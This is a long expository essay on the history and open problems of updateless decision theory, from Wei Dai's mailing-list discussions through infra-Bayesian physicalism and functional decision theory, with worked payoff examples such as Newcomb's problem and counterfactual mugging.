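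If the predictor doesn't simulate you, the answer depends on the consequence function. If the function includes only physical effects, your choice doesn't change the prediction, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more, but if your choice also changes the prediction, taking one box is better. Dai said that everything to do with causality belonged in Pc, but he left open how to derive it.

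A full description of the multiverse would probably be infinitely long, so Dai suggested using finite descriptions of the parts that matter to the decision. Assigning probabilities to these descriptions was harder. If all mathematical structures exist, each description is a collection of mathematical statements, most of which we have no hope of proving or disproving. Dai pointed out that computer scientists already bet on such statements, for instance on whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), but he knew of no method for betting optimally. The usual consistency requirements don't help, because they give every theorem a probability of one, which makes the agent logically omniscient again.

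In the test, you also switch your choice while your exact duplicates keep theirs, even though they can't choose differently from you. Dai took this approach for generality, since different observer-moments may want different things and then need game theory. Two days later, he wrote that if there is no reason to expect the observer-moments to settle for a worse result than they could all have, you can equally well think of yourself as being at all of them. UDT1 takes the second approach. It has no equilibrium test and no probability of being at a particular observer-moment, and it replaces the separate consequence functions with a single distribution over histories for each output.

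### Evidence about mathematics

In February 2003, Yudkowsky described on the Extropians list how choices could matter if all possible universes exist. He contrasted an "egoist-temporalist", who tries to control the probabilities of their own future experiences, with an "altruist-Platonist", who cares about how common happy experiences are in a timeless reality. The altruist-Platonist believes that this depends on the output of an abstract computation. The computation is deterministic and runs in many places, and we experience it as making a decision.

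This is very close to the idea that Yudkowsky and Dai each put forward in 2009. Dai quoted the passage in his reply of 11 February 2003, so he had read a short version of Yudkowsky's idea six years before they compared theories. He may still have been right that he got the idea from Tegmark's multiverse.

Dai was interested in how the two people would use probability. In one example, a computer prints what is supposed to be the millionth binary digit of pi, but in 1% of the branches of the multiverse it prints the wrong digit. You see a 0 and have to guess the true digit. You get a reward if you are right and a punishment of about equal size if you are wrong.

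The egoist uses Bayes' theorem to conclude that the digit has a 0.99 probability of being 0, and guesses 0. The altruist also guesses 0 but keeps the probability at 0.5. If the digit is 0, the people who see a 0 have 99% of the altruist's original measure, and if it is 1, they have only 1%. Guessing 0 therefore gives an even chance of rewarding a lot of people or punishing a few.

Dai warned that an altruist who also updated would count the evidence twice. It makes no difference to his example, but suppose you can decline to guess, and the punishment is 1,000 times as bad as the reward is good. If values are proportional to measure, guessing 0 is worth:

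| Reasoner | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 | −9.01 |
| Altruist who doesn't update | 0.5 × 0.99 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000 | −4.505 |
| Altruist who updates | 0.99 × 0.99 − 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 | +0.88 |

The first two decline, and the third makes a bad bet.

Dai found it striking that observations never change the altruist's opinions about mathematics. They only show how much measure the altruist's choice affects if a given statement is true. He called this "a very alien way of reasoning" and wasn't sure any human could practise it in daily life. In 2009 he recalled having such a thought in 2001. The wording of that recollection is closer to this message than to his 2007 list post, so he may have misdated the thought by two years.

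A similar question came up on the "everything" list in July 2005. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai imagined aliens selling boxes that they say are halting oracles, and an AI on Earth that doesn't believe them because it uses the universal distribution. To answer correctly for every program up to *n* bits long, a box needs *n* bits of information that no shorter program can supply, so the AI initially gives it a probability of about 2^(−*n*) of doing so. Even after a box has answered correctly up to some length, the AI gives it only a 2^(−100) chance, about one in 10^30, of continuing to do so for programs up to 100 bits longer. Dai thought a person would be much easier to convince.

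The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied that no finite mind could distinguish a box that does something uncomputable from one that just computes more than the mind can. Finney questioned whether any finite set of observations could change our beliefs about something as "ethereal and unphysical" as mathematics. That doubt is reasonable for the foundations of mathematics but too strong for ordinary mathematical facts, since we trust calculators and Dai's altruist acts on the printout.

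Two months later, Dai returned to the approach he had taken from Lipman, on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and other future technology. Yudkowsky had mentioned attempts to do without logical omniscience by using "impossible possible worlds", and said he was working on the problem himself. In *mathematical reasoning* (2005), Dai replied that these attempts had produced little beyond some formalism and didn't explain how people come to believe some unproved conjectures and not others.

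Dai was also dissatisfied with AIXI-tl, a version of Hutter's agent with limited resources, and with Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine. As he described them, both start with a policy written by hand and then look for changes they can prove are improvements. The initial policy assumes that some mathematical conjectures are true, and the AI can't drop an assumption without proving it false. For example, an AI that starts out trusting a cipher would have to keep using it even if code-breakers had spent years coming close to breaking it, as long as nobody had proved it weak.

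Dai knew from his own work in cryptography how much people rely on unproved mathematics. Nobody could prove that any cipher was hard to break, since that would require at least proving that P and NP are different. He considered whether a powerful AI could avoid this reliance by proving or disproving whatever it needed to know. But the mathematician Gregory Chaitin had argued that many natural questions may be independent of the usual axioms, in which case no amount of computing power could settle them from those axioms. Chaitin wanted mathematicians to work more like physicists. Dai thought they largely did already, but nobody seemed to know how to formalise the process for an AI.

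### A mathematical structure that makes decisions

In March 2006, Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, asked the "everything" list whether physical existence differs from mathematical existence. He approached the question by describing how an ideal decision-maker would choose:

1. Identify the mathematical structure that corresponds to "me", meaning my present observer-moment.
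2. Identify the mathematical structures that contain it.
3. Decide which of these I care about.
4. For each option, deduce its consequences in each structure I care about.
5. Take the option with the consequences I prefer overall.

Physical existence has no obvious role in this. In the third step, you might decide to care only about structures that exist physically, but Dai didn't see how you could identify them or why you would have to ignore the others.

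Marchal told Dai that the first step was impossible from a first-person point of view and otherwise possible only by a lucky guess. He added that the second step would then produce an infinity of structures that you couldn't name. UDT1 avoids the first difficulty by giving the algorithm its own source code and input.

Another list member, Brent Meeker, objected that the procedure seemed to assume a kind of dualism, in which you are a mathematical structure and also stand outside it making decisions. Dai answered that he was a mathematical structure that cares and makes decisions. He argued that such a structure could not skip the five steps and deduce what it was going to do. If there were a method for predicting your own decisions, somebody could build an AI that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite.

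In 2002, Dai showed that an agent who already knew its own decision would have nothing to decide. Here he adds the claim that no agent can know its decision in advance. But the contrarian AI proves only that no method of prediction works for every agent. A person who always orders the cheapest dish on the menu, for example, can predict their order quite safely.

The fourth step also hides the old problem. A mathematical structure that contains you contains only one decision at that point, so to evaluate any other option, you would have to deduce the consequences of a false statement. UDT1 instead uses its mathematical intuition to assign probabilities to the logical consequences of each output. This is also the theory's answer to Dai's 1998 question. To see what a choice changes, the agent compares several suppositions about the same whole before it knows which one is true.

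### Reasoning about outputs the agent won't return

For this to work, the agent needs sensible beliefs of the form "if I return Y, then E will happen", including for outputs it won't return. Logic alone doesn't provide them. Suppose the algorithm S can take $5 or $10. Let X be the statement "if S takes the $5, it gets $5, and if S takes the $10, it gets nothing". S searches for a proof of X, takes the $5 if it finds one, and takes the $10 otherwise.

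If S searches for long enough, it takes the $5, though you would expect it to take the $10 because X looks false. If X has a proof, S finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if X has a proof, X is true, and S's own logic can prove this. The logician Martin Löb showed that a system that can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" can also prove X. S therefore finds a proof of X and ends up with $5 less than it could have had, without having proved anything false.

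Dai's contrarian AI suggests a repair, which is a rule that makes S immediately take any option it proves it won't take. From the rules of the game, S can prove that taking the $10 gets it $10. If it could prove X too, it could conclude that it won't take the $10, and the new rule would then make it take the $10. Its logic would have proved something false. So as long as the logic is sound, S can't prove X. But this works only if S can check for every possible proof, and a real agent has to stop searching at some point.

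Probabilities have a similar problem. The obvious way to evaluate an output is to update on S returning it, which requires dividing by the probability that S does so. If S is certain that it won't take the $10, that probability is zero. If S is only almost certain, the answer may depend on strange cases. Suppose S gives itself a 0.1% chance of taking the $10, entirely because its circuits might fail, and nine out of ten such failures would also destroy the money. Taking the $10 is then worth an average of $1, so S takes the $5 and never tests its low estimate of the other option.

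The alternative is to stipulate a different output for S and keep the rest of mathematics the same, but this requires specifying what "the rest" includes. If 7 + 5 were 13, would 8 + 5 be 14? If S returned something different, the output of any program that always gives the same answer as S should change too, while the rules of arithmetic presumably shouldn't. A later variant of UDT, called ambient decision theory, adds each possible output as an assumption to a logical theory and treats whatever follows as the consequences of that output. This states the problem more precisely, but enough deduction would reveal a contradiction in every theory except the one that assumes S's actual output.

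*Towards a New Decision Theory* leaves all of this to the mathematical intuition, and in March 2026 Dai was still referring people to that post. Even a perfect mathematical intuition might not satisfy everyone. In a LessWrong discussion of a puzzle in which the agent can simulate its own predictor, one critic asked whether logical dependence is the right kind of dependence for making decisions. The critic wrote that it might be, but that UDT's use of it is not a sufficient reason to think so.

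## Which computations count as the agent

To reason about the logical consequences of its output, an agent has to know which parts of the world depend on that output. In 1999, Dai and others were discussing the related question of when a physical system runs a given program. They wanted to know which systems contain a conscious observer and how much each one adds to the observer's measure.

### When does a machine run a program?

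In January 1999, when Dai asked whether consciousness depends on information or computation, Finney said all that matters is whether the right program runs somewhere. He told Dai he still hoped for an objective test of whether a system has "instantiated" a program. Another list member denied that any instrument could detect consciousness. Finney replied that you can find out which program a computer is running by probing its circuits, and that the same should be possible with brains.

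Dai leaned towards information because nobody had a formal definition of instantiation. Mallah (1999), in *The implementation problem*, replied that nobody could say when a physical system contains the right information either. He thought a system runs a program only if its states follow one another as the program requires and preserve the structure of the program's information, such as which bit is which. The first condition alone is too easy to meet. You could label the successive positions of a clock's hands with the states of a chess program, in order, and each state would lead to the right next one. The clock fails the second condition because nothing in it corresponds to the individual squares of the board.

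The argument moved to the Extropians list in March. Yudkowsky had given up the view that a mind is just a running program, because he couldn't define "running" in a way that didn't depend on the observer. Finney (1999), in *Computability of consciousness*, reduced the problem to three claims that all seem true but can't all be:

- It is a matter of interpretation whether a system is running a particular program.
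- You can create any conscious being by running the right program.
- It is an objective matter whether a particular conscious being exists.

Yudkowsky denied that programs can create conscious beings. Moravec thought the existence of conscious beings isn't objective, so that from some points of view a sofa contains Albert Einstein's mind just as much as Einstein's brain did. Finney preferred to deny that everything is open to interpretation. He argued that a fairly short set of rules can match the events in Einstein's brain to his thoughts, while the rules for the sofa would be enormously long. Yudkowsky admired the summary but didn't change his mind. He expected physics to be noncomputable, and wanted a definition that he couldn't "poke three dozen holes in".

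Mallah and the philosopher David Chalmers had already made serious attempts to define when a physical system runs a program. As Bostrom explained to Dai, Chalmers had represented a program's state as a list of parts and required the physical system to have a separate component for each, which rules out the clock. But Chalmers gave each component a fixed region of space, and Finney objected that this would exclude people, since we move around. Mallah instead let another program find the components, and proposed using the simplest one that works.

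Finney had once made a similar proposal, and others had rejected it. He now told Dai that Mallah's version had the same fault. Which program is simplest depends on the programming language, and you can always invent a language in which the rules for finding Einstein in the sofa are short. If consciousness is an objective fact, it can't depend on which language you choose. Finney thought this objection was probably fatal.

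Mallah also considered recordings. If you write out every bit of a computation on a large sheet, one line per step, and move a bar down the sheet one line at a time, the bits under the bar go through the same states as the original computer. Mallah didn't want to call this a computation, because the bar does almost nothing and he would then have to say that a still picture could be conscious. His proposal excluded the recording, though he admitted that the proposal needed changes for other reasons.

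In June, Dai suggested that a computational theory of consciousness might not need a definition of instantiation. UDASSA measures how long a program has to be to produce a description of your mind, so nobody has to decide whether the sofa is running Einstein's mind. Finney found this promising but thought it might be too unusual for most people, because it brings other universes into the theory of consciousness and makes it matter how your computer is built. Computationalists normally hold that only the program matters.

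### What an agent may care about

By February 2001, Dai's proposed decision procedure no longer required the agent to be conscious, since even an unconscious oracle could look for instances of itself. Mallah objected that the agent's goals would still involve consciousness, because any reasonable goal depends on how much measure various conscious thoughts have. One such goal is to maximise the number of thoughts that are happier than "life sucks". To pursue it, you still have to identify conscious thoughts in a mathematical model and measure them.

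Dai replied that "one can care about any property of the entire structure of computation". You might treat conscious and unconscious computations alike, or care less about people in a simulation than about people at your own level of reality. Dai saw nothing ill-defined or self-defeating in either attitude, and he expected evolution to work against caring about simulated people as if they were real. A goal based only on the measure of conscious thoughts can't distinguish simulated people from real ones, because the same thought can occur in both.

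Dai's reply separates what your decision affects from what you care about. His procedure can work out the effects without a class of conscious observers. But someone who cares about conscious thoughts still has to recognise them in a program's history, and Mallah's objection still applies there.

### How a program can depend on S

The criterion in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is about what the decision affects. Suppose S is a program that assesses loan applications, and X is yours. S returns one bit for "approve" or "refuse", followed by an interest rate. Other programs could depend on its answer in several ways:

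| Relation to S | Example | What changes if S approves X instead of refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls S on X | Your bank's computer runs S on your application | The bank lends you the money |
| Calls an equivalent of S | Another bank has rewritten S in a different language, and the new program always gives the same answers | The other bank approves you too |
| Uses part of S's output | A credit agency has a program that works out only the first bit | The agency records an approval, whatever the interest rate |
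| Agrees with S on some inputs | A third bank uses the same rules as S for loans under $10,000 and different rules above that | The third bank approves you if your loan is small |

None of these programs has to be conscious or share the agent's memories.

Agreement on some inputs isn't enough, though. Suppose S approves your application, and a careless lender's program approves everybody. The two programs agree about you, but the lender's would have approved you even if S had refused. The agent needs a reason, before it knows either answer, to expect the other program's answer to change with its own. Dai leaves that judgement to the mathematical intuition.

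Deciding which computations count as the agent is especially hard when the agents are only somewhat alike. In 2009, Dai argued that the two AI designers in his prisoner's dilemma decide independently. One commenter replied that if you know anything about the other player, even just that they exist, there is already a "minuscule amount" of dependence between you. Yudkowsky's rule was to cooperate only if doing so makes the other player's cooperation sufficiently more likely.

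The payoffs in Dai's game with three AIs determine how strongly the other player's choice must depend on yours before you should cooperate. Let *a* be the probability that the other player cooperates if you do, and *b* the probability that they cooperate if you defect. Cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 6*b* + (1 − *b*), or 1 + 5*b*, so you should cooperate if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.2. If the other player cooperates 60% of the time when you do and 45% of the time when you don't, you get an average of 3 by cooperating and 3.25 by defecting, so you should defect even though their choice depends on yours.

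Another comment described a player who reasons like everyone else but has a brain lesion that makes him defect without realising it. If everyone else cooperates, he gains at their expense. Someone replied that he was just lucky, and that this gives nobody a reason to get a lesion. Under Dai's criterion, the man's reasoning may depend on the same computation as yours, but his action doesn't, so you would leave his action out when adding up the consequences of your choice.

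The criterion also deals with some of the puzzles from 1999. A program that counts upward will eventually print one record in which S approves your loan and another in which it refuses. It prints both regardless of what S returns, so S can ignore it. S can also ignore the sofa, because its molecules would have moved in the same way if S had given a different answer. You would only have needed different rules for interpreting them.

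Mallah's recording counts if somebody made it by running S, because different answers would have put different bits on the sheet. This is true whether or not the recording is conscious. A sheet of random bits that happened to match wouldn't count.

The criterion is much harder to apply to a physical universe than to the banks. A program that simulates physics moves particles around and has no line that calls S. To find the consequences of its choice, the agent has to work out that a certain lump of simulated matter will do whatever S returns.

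### If every computation runs somewhere

Suppose the agent cares about every program. For any input X, you can write a program that runs S on X and then does something good or bad, depending on the answer. Every possible input is therefore given to S in some program, including perfectly convincing false ones. If a robot's camera shows a bridge, there is one program in which the bridge is real and another in which the picture is fake and the robot will fall into a river if it tries to cross.

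Weights can deal with most of these deceptions. If the program with the real bridge is 1,000 bits long and faking the picture takes another 40 bits, the deceptive program has about a trillionth of the real one's weight. The robot can ignore the deceptive program unless about a trillion times as much is at stake in it.

Infinitely many programs are manageable too, as long as the stakes have a limit. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the robot's choice can't change the value of any program's history by more than 10, the total effect can't be more than 10. But if the choice is worth 3 in the first program, 9 in the second, 27 in the third and so on, the weighted contributions are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on. Their sum is infinite, so the expected utility doesn't exist, even though the weights add up to one.

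Weighting the programs also doesn't help when one program runs S infinitely many times. If each run earns somebody a dollar, the program's history contains infinitely many dollars, and multiplying by a small weight doesn't make the total finite. UDASSA gives less weight to instances that are harder to find, but UDT1 has no such rule. A designer who wants distant instances to count for less has to write that into the utility function.

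Schmidhuber's program that runs all the others makes this problem hard to avoid. It is very short, so it gets a large weight, and its history contains every run of S on every input. Higgo took Schmidhuber to mean that only this program is needed, and concluded that it doesn't matter how much noise surrounds a mind. If Higgo was right, there is only one program, so weighting programs achieves nothing, and only the utility function for that program's history can determine which universes matter most.

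Finney's objection about the choice of programming language causes less trouble here, because the weights in UDT don't have to be objective.

Loose standards for what counts as implementing a computation can still cause problems through the agent's values. Suppose a robot wants as many happy minds as possible and accepts any set of rules for finding a mind in a physical object. It will then find every possible happy mind in every sofa, so nothing it does can change the total. Giving less weight to minds that take longer rules to find would solve this, provided the robot's designer chooses a language for writing the rules in which those for sofas are long.

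### A definition and its price

In 2023, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism as an answer to some of Dai's questions. The theory is meant to define which computations a world runs. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each option by the distribution under which that option does worst.

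Each of the agent's hypotheses covers both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. An operation that Kosoy calls the bridge transform determines which computations the world is running. Roughly, a world runs a program if the world would have been different had the program's result been different. This is close to Dai's criterion, but it is defined mathematically instead of relying on an unspecified intuition.

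The drawback is that an agent's values can guide its choices only if running more computations never makes things worse, a rule Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. The bridge transform can show that a world runs certain computations, but it can never rule out that the world runs others as well. Because the agent judges its options by the worst case, it has to assume that any computation it considers bad is running no matter what it chooses, so it has no reason to try to prevent that computation.

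For example, one computer might simulate a happy person, and another the same person along with somebody in agony. An agent that obeys the principle can't prefer the first computer. In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy reluctantly considered the idea that people who seem to be in such agony are temporarily "zombies", with no experiences. This would be a bad principle for anyone deciding which simulations to run.

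The theory would need a different bridge transform to allow other values. Kosoy thought one might exist, because nobody had derived the current one from basic axioms and it was only the first natural candidate found that did everything she wanted.

Her theory allows a limited form of selfishness, in which an agent cares only about its own observations. But if there are several copies of the agent, each has to value all of them equally. Kosoy didn't see this as a serious objection, because it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies. She compared failing to do so to making plans that you know your later self will abandon. In both cases, she thought, a rational agent would settle the disagreement by negotiating with itself.

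### People who can't read their own code

UDT1 requires an agent to consult its own source code, S, which people can't do. They may not even be able to say which part of their thinking is S.

The choice of S can affect ordinary decisions. Suppose a gift to a village fund costs the giver $10 and pays everyone in the village, including the giver, 50 cents. If you care only about your own money and your decision affects nobody else's, giving loses you $9.50. If *n* people, including you, will all make the same decision for the same reasons, giving is worth 0.5*n* − 10 dollars to you, so you should give if *n* is more than 20. If S is your entire brain, *n* is 1, but if S is only the argument you have just gone through, *n* might be 300, and giving would gain you $140.

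Kosoy suggested that people may have something like unconscious access to their source code, because they have an intuitive sense of what kind of mind would count as "you". This intuition may help with copies, but it is less useful in the village. The people who matter there are neighbours who happen to reason as you do, and few of us would think of them as ourselves.

She also thought a version of her theory might let an agent be uncertain about its own code. In the village, you could assign a 10% probability to there being 300 linked decisions and a 90% probability to yours being the only one. Giving would then have an expected value of 0.1 × $140 − 0.9 × $9.50, or $5.45. But you would still need a way to arrive at the 10%.

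Kosoy's proposal to treat people as standing outside the physical world avoids the difficulty because such agents don't need their source code. They still behave much as UDT recommends in some versions of Newcomb's problem, but they might behave differently when trading with worlds where they never existed. Kosoy suspected that they would always end up believing they were in a simulation. They might then bargain with whoever was running it, and come to act like agents that see themselves as part of the physical world. She didn't dare speculate what this would look like in humans.

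Dai wasn't persuaded that the problems were close to a solution. He admitted that his usual scepticism about new ideas had once "backfired spectacularly", when he paid little attention to a message from the inventor of Bitcoin. But in his experience, a philosophical problem that looks almost solved tends to produce new ones, and he thought Kosoy's approach had a good chance of getting stuck on one of them.

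## Whether the theory needs all universes to exist

UDT's decision rule doesn't refer to whether a universe exists. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent weighs the histories of the programs on its list, and a designer can put a program on that list without believing that it describes anything real. In 2002 and 2003, members of the "everything" mailing list had argued about the more practical question of whether it would be rational to do anything differently if all worlds were real.

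### The debate on the mailing list

*Morality and Many Worlds* (Finney, December 2002) discusses a short story by Greg Egan about a quantum computer that runs a mind without letting it split. A mind on this machine makes each decision only one way, so it needn't worry about counterparts who chose the opposite. Finney didn't think the worry was reasonable, because he still believed that your decisions change the proportion of universes in which you do one thing or the other.

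Finney's example was driving too fast down a residential street. Suppose this carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of killing a child, and you get home without hitting anybody. He held that you have still done real harm, because a child died in some of the universes. If there is only one universe, you took a risk but harmed nobody. The two views differ only over how you should feel when you get home, and not over whether to speed, since a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death has the same expected harm as a death in 1/100,000 of the universes.

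Finney also gave an example, taken from Dai's posts of mid-2002, in which the advice changes. Before tossing a coin, you choose which fruit you will get on heads and which on tails. You slightly prefer apples to oranges, but you also like having different fruits in different worlds. Say an apple is worth 10, an orange 9, and the variety another 2. Choosing apples for both outcomes gives 10. Choosing an apple on heads and an orange on tails gives 9.5 on average if only one outcome happens, and 11.5 if both do. Finney now thought a rational person could choose the orange for this reason, though in June 2002 he had argued against this sort of preference. He added that the advice changes only if your preferences depend on how the worlds compare with one another. If you value each world separately, you choose apples whether one outcome happens or both.

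Tim May, a retired Intel physicist on the list, was unconvinced. He wrote in *Possible Worlds, Logic, and MWI* (2003) that the calculations are the same whether other worlds are actual or merely possible. He assumed all his counterparts were doing their best in their own universes, and he meant to do the same in his. Dai told him he was "taking the question too personally". The issue was whether rationality requires everyone to ignore the other branches or also allows people to consider them. Dai thought a theory should allow both, since you can represent someone like May as caring about all the branches in a particular way.

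May (2003), in *Quantum Decision Theory*, answered with an argument from causal decision theory, citing the book by Joyce that Dai had recommended. May argued that branches have no effect on one another, so nobody can improve another branch by accepting a worse result in this one. May thought that a person who chose the orange was only hoping that her counterparts would do something similar, and was confusing evidence of a good result with causing one.

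This objection fails for the fruit, because you choose before the toss and your choice causes what happens in both branches. May also asked for a prediction that would distinguish many worlds from other interpretations of quantum mechanics, and he ruled out any difference that came only from what people believe. But Dai hadn't claimed that anybody would observe anything different. He was asking what people should do if they already accept the theory, and someone who values variety across worlds has an answer.

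The existence of other worlds matters more directly if you can cooperate with their inhabitants. Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that if we care about what happens in distant civilisations, we should take the values of some of their inhabitants into account, because this makes it more likely that they do the same for us. Suppose you can give up something worth 1 to you to provide a benefit worth 5 to a distant civilisation, which has the same choice about you. If *p* is the probability that it exists and decides as you do, and you otherwise get nothing from it, cooperating is worth 5*p* − 1 to you. You should therefore cooperate if *p* is above 20%, but not if you are sure that the civilisation doesn't exist.

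### One bet with three kinds of coin

May's causal objection is much stronger when you choose after the toss, as you do in counterfactual mugging. Omega asks you for $100, and says it would have given you $10,000 if the coin had come out the other way, provided it predicted that you would pay in this case. Suppose you have had no chance to commit yourself beforehand. The reasons for paying then depend on what kind of coin Omega used:

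| The coin | Who gets $10,000 if you are someone who pays |
|---|---|
| An ordinary coin, in a single real world | Nobody |
| A quantum coin, with each outcome real in its own branch | Your counterpart in the other branch |
| A digit of pi that you didn't know | Nobody, and nobody could have |

Drescher had noticed that the case for paying is easiest to see with the quantum coin. May quoted a joke by the philosopher R. I. G. Hughes that even the National Security Council would struggle to move funds from his Swiss bank account in one world to its counterpart in another. Omega's offer makes a similar transfer possible, since you give up $100 here and your counterpart there is $10,000 better off. You don't have to be sure the other branch exists. If you give it a probability of *c* and care as much about a dollar there as about a dollar here, paying is worth 10,000*c* − 100, so you should pay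 if *c* is above 1%.

The existence of the other world isn't enough to justify paying. You also have to care about your counterpart there, and somebody who wants money only for the person in this branch will refuse. You must also accept that your decision can be a reason to expect something it doesn't cause. In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny (2023) points out that orthodox causal decision theorists won't pay even if they care about the other branch, because nothing they do now can affect it.

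If there is only one world and Omega tosses an ordinary coin, the outcome in which it would have paid you never happened, and handing over $100 makes nobody richer. An agent using UDT1 pays anyway, but someone who doesn't already have its preferences needs a reason to adopt them. *SUDT*, a post presenting a simplified version of the theory, discusses a related puzzle using "l-zombies", people who would be conscious if anybody ran the computations that describe them. It argues that the updateless answer is correct whether or not there are any l-zombies. If that is right, the argument for not updating can't depend on whether the people who would benefit exist.

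In the third version, Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi. It asks you for $100 because the digit is even, and says it would have paid you if the digit had been odd. This time the other outcome contradicts mathematics, so not even Tegmark's collection of all consistent structures contains a world where it happened. Changing the axioms wouldn't add such a world, because a finite calculation determines the digit and gives the same result in any consistent system that can do ordinary arithmetic.

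An agent can be uncertain about the digit before calculating it and could go on choosing as if it were uncertain afterwards, which people call logical updatelessness. The altruist whom Dai described in February 2003 is only partly updateless in this sense, because their own calculations can change their opinions about mathematics but a printout never can. If the altruist had only Omega's word for the digit, they would presumably still give each parity a probability of 1/2, so paying would be worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. After calculating the digit themselves, they would refuse. An altruist who expected this offer would therefore have a reason not to do the calculation.

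A large multiverse might help in a different way. Stastny mentions that there may be worlds where Omega bet on the opposite parity. Suppose some Omegas pay when the digit is odd and others pay when it is even, and each predicts what you would do if it asked you for money. The digit is even everywhere, so the second group gives $10,000 to people who would have paid. If your choice is correlated with theirs, real people benefit from it. But this depends on what other Omegas do, and Stastny notes that somebody may have picked the mathematical fact in such problems by a fixed rule, with no opposite bet anywhere.

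Repeating the bet makes paying look even stranger. Suppose Omega comes back every week and always uses the same digit. An agent that never stops weighing the impossible outcome pays $5,200 a year for as long as Omega keeps asking. You might think paying is right the first time but feel, after a few years, that you are wasting money on a world that couldn't have existed.

### Reasons for not updating

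Stastny considers what could persuade a person who wasn't born using UDT to act as if they had been. One answer is that before the toss, you would commit to paying if you could. You can't list all the problems like Omega's in advance, so you make one general commitment to do whatever you would have wanted to commit to. LessWrong writers call the resulting theory "Son of X", where X is the theory you used when you made the commitment.

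This reason requires only one world and some uncertainty about the future. It doesn't cover bets that began before you committed. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a page on LessWrong's wiki, works through the timing for an Omega that scans you and later simulates you. A causal decision theorist will promise to pay if asked before the scan, because the promise affects what the simulation does. After the scan, the same person will refuse, even if nobody has seen the coin yet. An evidential decision theorist, who treats their own choices as evidence, will promise to pay at any time until they see the coin.

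The commitment can also cover mathematical facts, as long as you make it before you learn them. You would then keep using the probabilities you had when you made it. But it doesn't justify ignoring a fact you already knew, such as that pi begins with a 3.

Another reason is that an agent's earlier and later selves shouldn't work against each other. The wiki page's first example involves no copies or predictors. Some people value a reward in proportion to its size divided by the delay, so $100 in one week is as good to them as $200 in two weeks. If both rewards are a year further away, they clearly prefer the $200. If both are half a week closer, they prefer the $100, because 100/0.5 is 200 and 200/1.5 is only about 133. So they will plan to wait for the $200 and then abandon the plan. The page presents UDT as a solution to such conflicts and doesn't mention a multiverse when explaining why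 anyone would want it.

In its other example, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose a theft costs her $10 and revenge costs her another $50. Once Bob has stolen, revenge only makes things worse for her, so standard game theory rules it out as irrational. But if everyone steals from people who let it go, and only 1% steal from people who always take revenge, then letting it go costs $10 on average and always taking revenge costs 60 cents. UDT allows Alice to carry out the threat because it judges the whole policy by what she could expect before Bob made his choice.

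However, you can avoid abandoning your plans without doing any of this. In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Sylvester Kollin pointed out that philosophers already have a theory called sophisticated choice, in which you predict what you will later want and make only plans that you will carry out. A sophisticated chooser knows they won't pay Omega, so they never make a plan to pay that they would later abandon.

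Dai replied that such a person would still change their own decision theory before the toss if they could. He suggested asking whether an agent that could choose any decision theory would keep the one it has. Kollin said that philosophers had discussed a very similar test, called "self-recommendation", and agreed that sophisticated choice might fail it. UDT may have trouble with it too. Dai's game with three AIs had already shown that an agent can sometimes gain by giving up a theory of this kind, and a LessWrong post of June 2025 argued that a close relative of UDT "does not endorse itself in asymmetric games". Resolute choice, which means keeping to your plan, would give you a reason to pay Omega if you had planned to, but not if you had never made a plan.

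You might instead care about what would have happened. People regret near misses, and they could put some value on the $10,000 they would have received, even though that outcome isn't real. This works for bets that began before you could commit. It is harder to extend to the digit of pi, because you would have to care about what happens in worlds that contradict arithmetic, which Stastny finds "nonsensical".

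A variant treats the agent as a kind of deontologist, who cares only about acting rightly and defines a right act by UDT's formula. The other possibilities are then just numbers in a calculation, so the agent needn't believe in or care about them. LessWrong readers objected that you can describe any agent this way, including one that always takes the first option it hears. The description is consistent, but it doesn't explain why anyone should adopt this formula.

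Stastny also considers whether you might be the simulation Omega uses to make its prediction. If you think this has a probability of 1/2 and you want the real person to do well, paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because a simulated person's choice causes Omega to pay. But the argument makes Omega less honest than the puzzle supposes, since Omega would be telling a simulated person that the coin had landed heads when it had landed tails.

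Omega may not need to simulate you exactly. If you want paperclips, it could simulate someone who reasons just like you but wants staplers, and neither of you would want to help the other. The argument also requires a theory about which observer you are. Stastny notes that some combinations of such theories with decision theories lead people to accept sets of bets that are certain to lose.

He thinks this last difficulty is the strongest argument for UDT. If reasoning about one's place among observers is dubious and leads to self-defeating bets, a theory that avoids it has an advantage. This was also Dai's original motive, and the argument applies even in a single universe once somebody can copy people. But it gives no reason to pay in the digit-of-pi case. Stastny concludes that there may be no compelling reason to ignore mathematical facts that you knew from the start.

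### Functional decision theory and policy choice

Later theories keep much of UDT's behaviour without relying on a multiverse. The best known is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure recommended a given act. One of their examples, which needs only one world and a reliable predictor, is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The agent sees $1,000 in one box and $1 million in the other, and still takes only the million. If its procedure recommended taking both, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the second box empty.

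Dai doesn't object to people calling FDT a version of UDT, but he turned down an offer to co-author the paper on it. In a comment on Stastny's post, he explained that he didn't want to endorse FDT as the best candidate so far or as the main basis for further research. FDT requires the agent to imagine that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't in fact give. Dai thought this might be unnecessary, because it might be enough to ask what the agent should expect on learning that it will return a certain output. This disagreement is about how to reason from a choice to its consequences, and you can take either side whether or not you think other universes exist.

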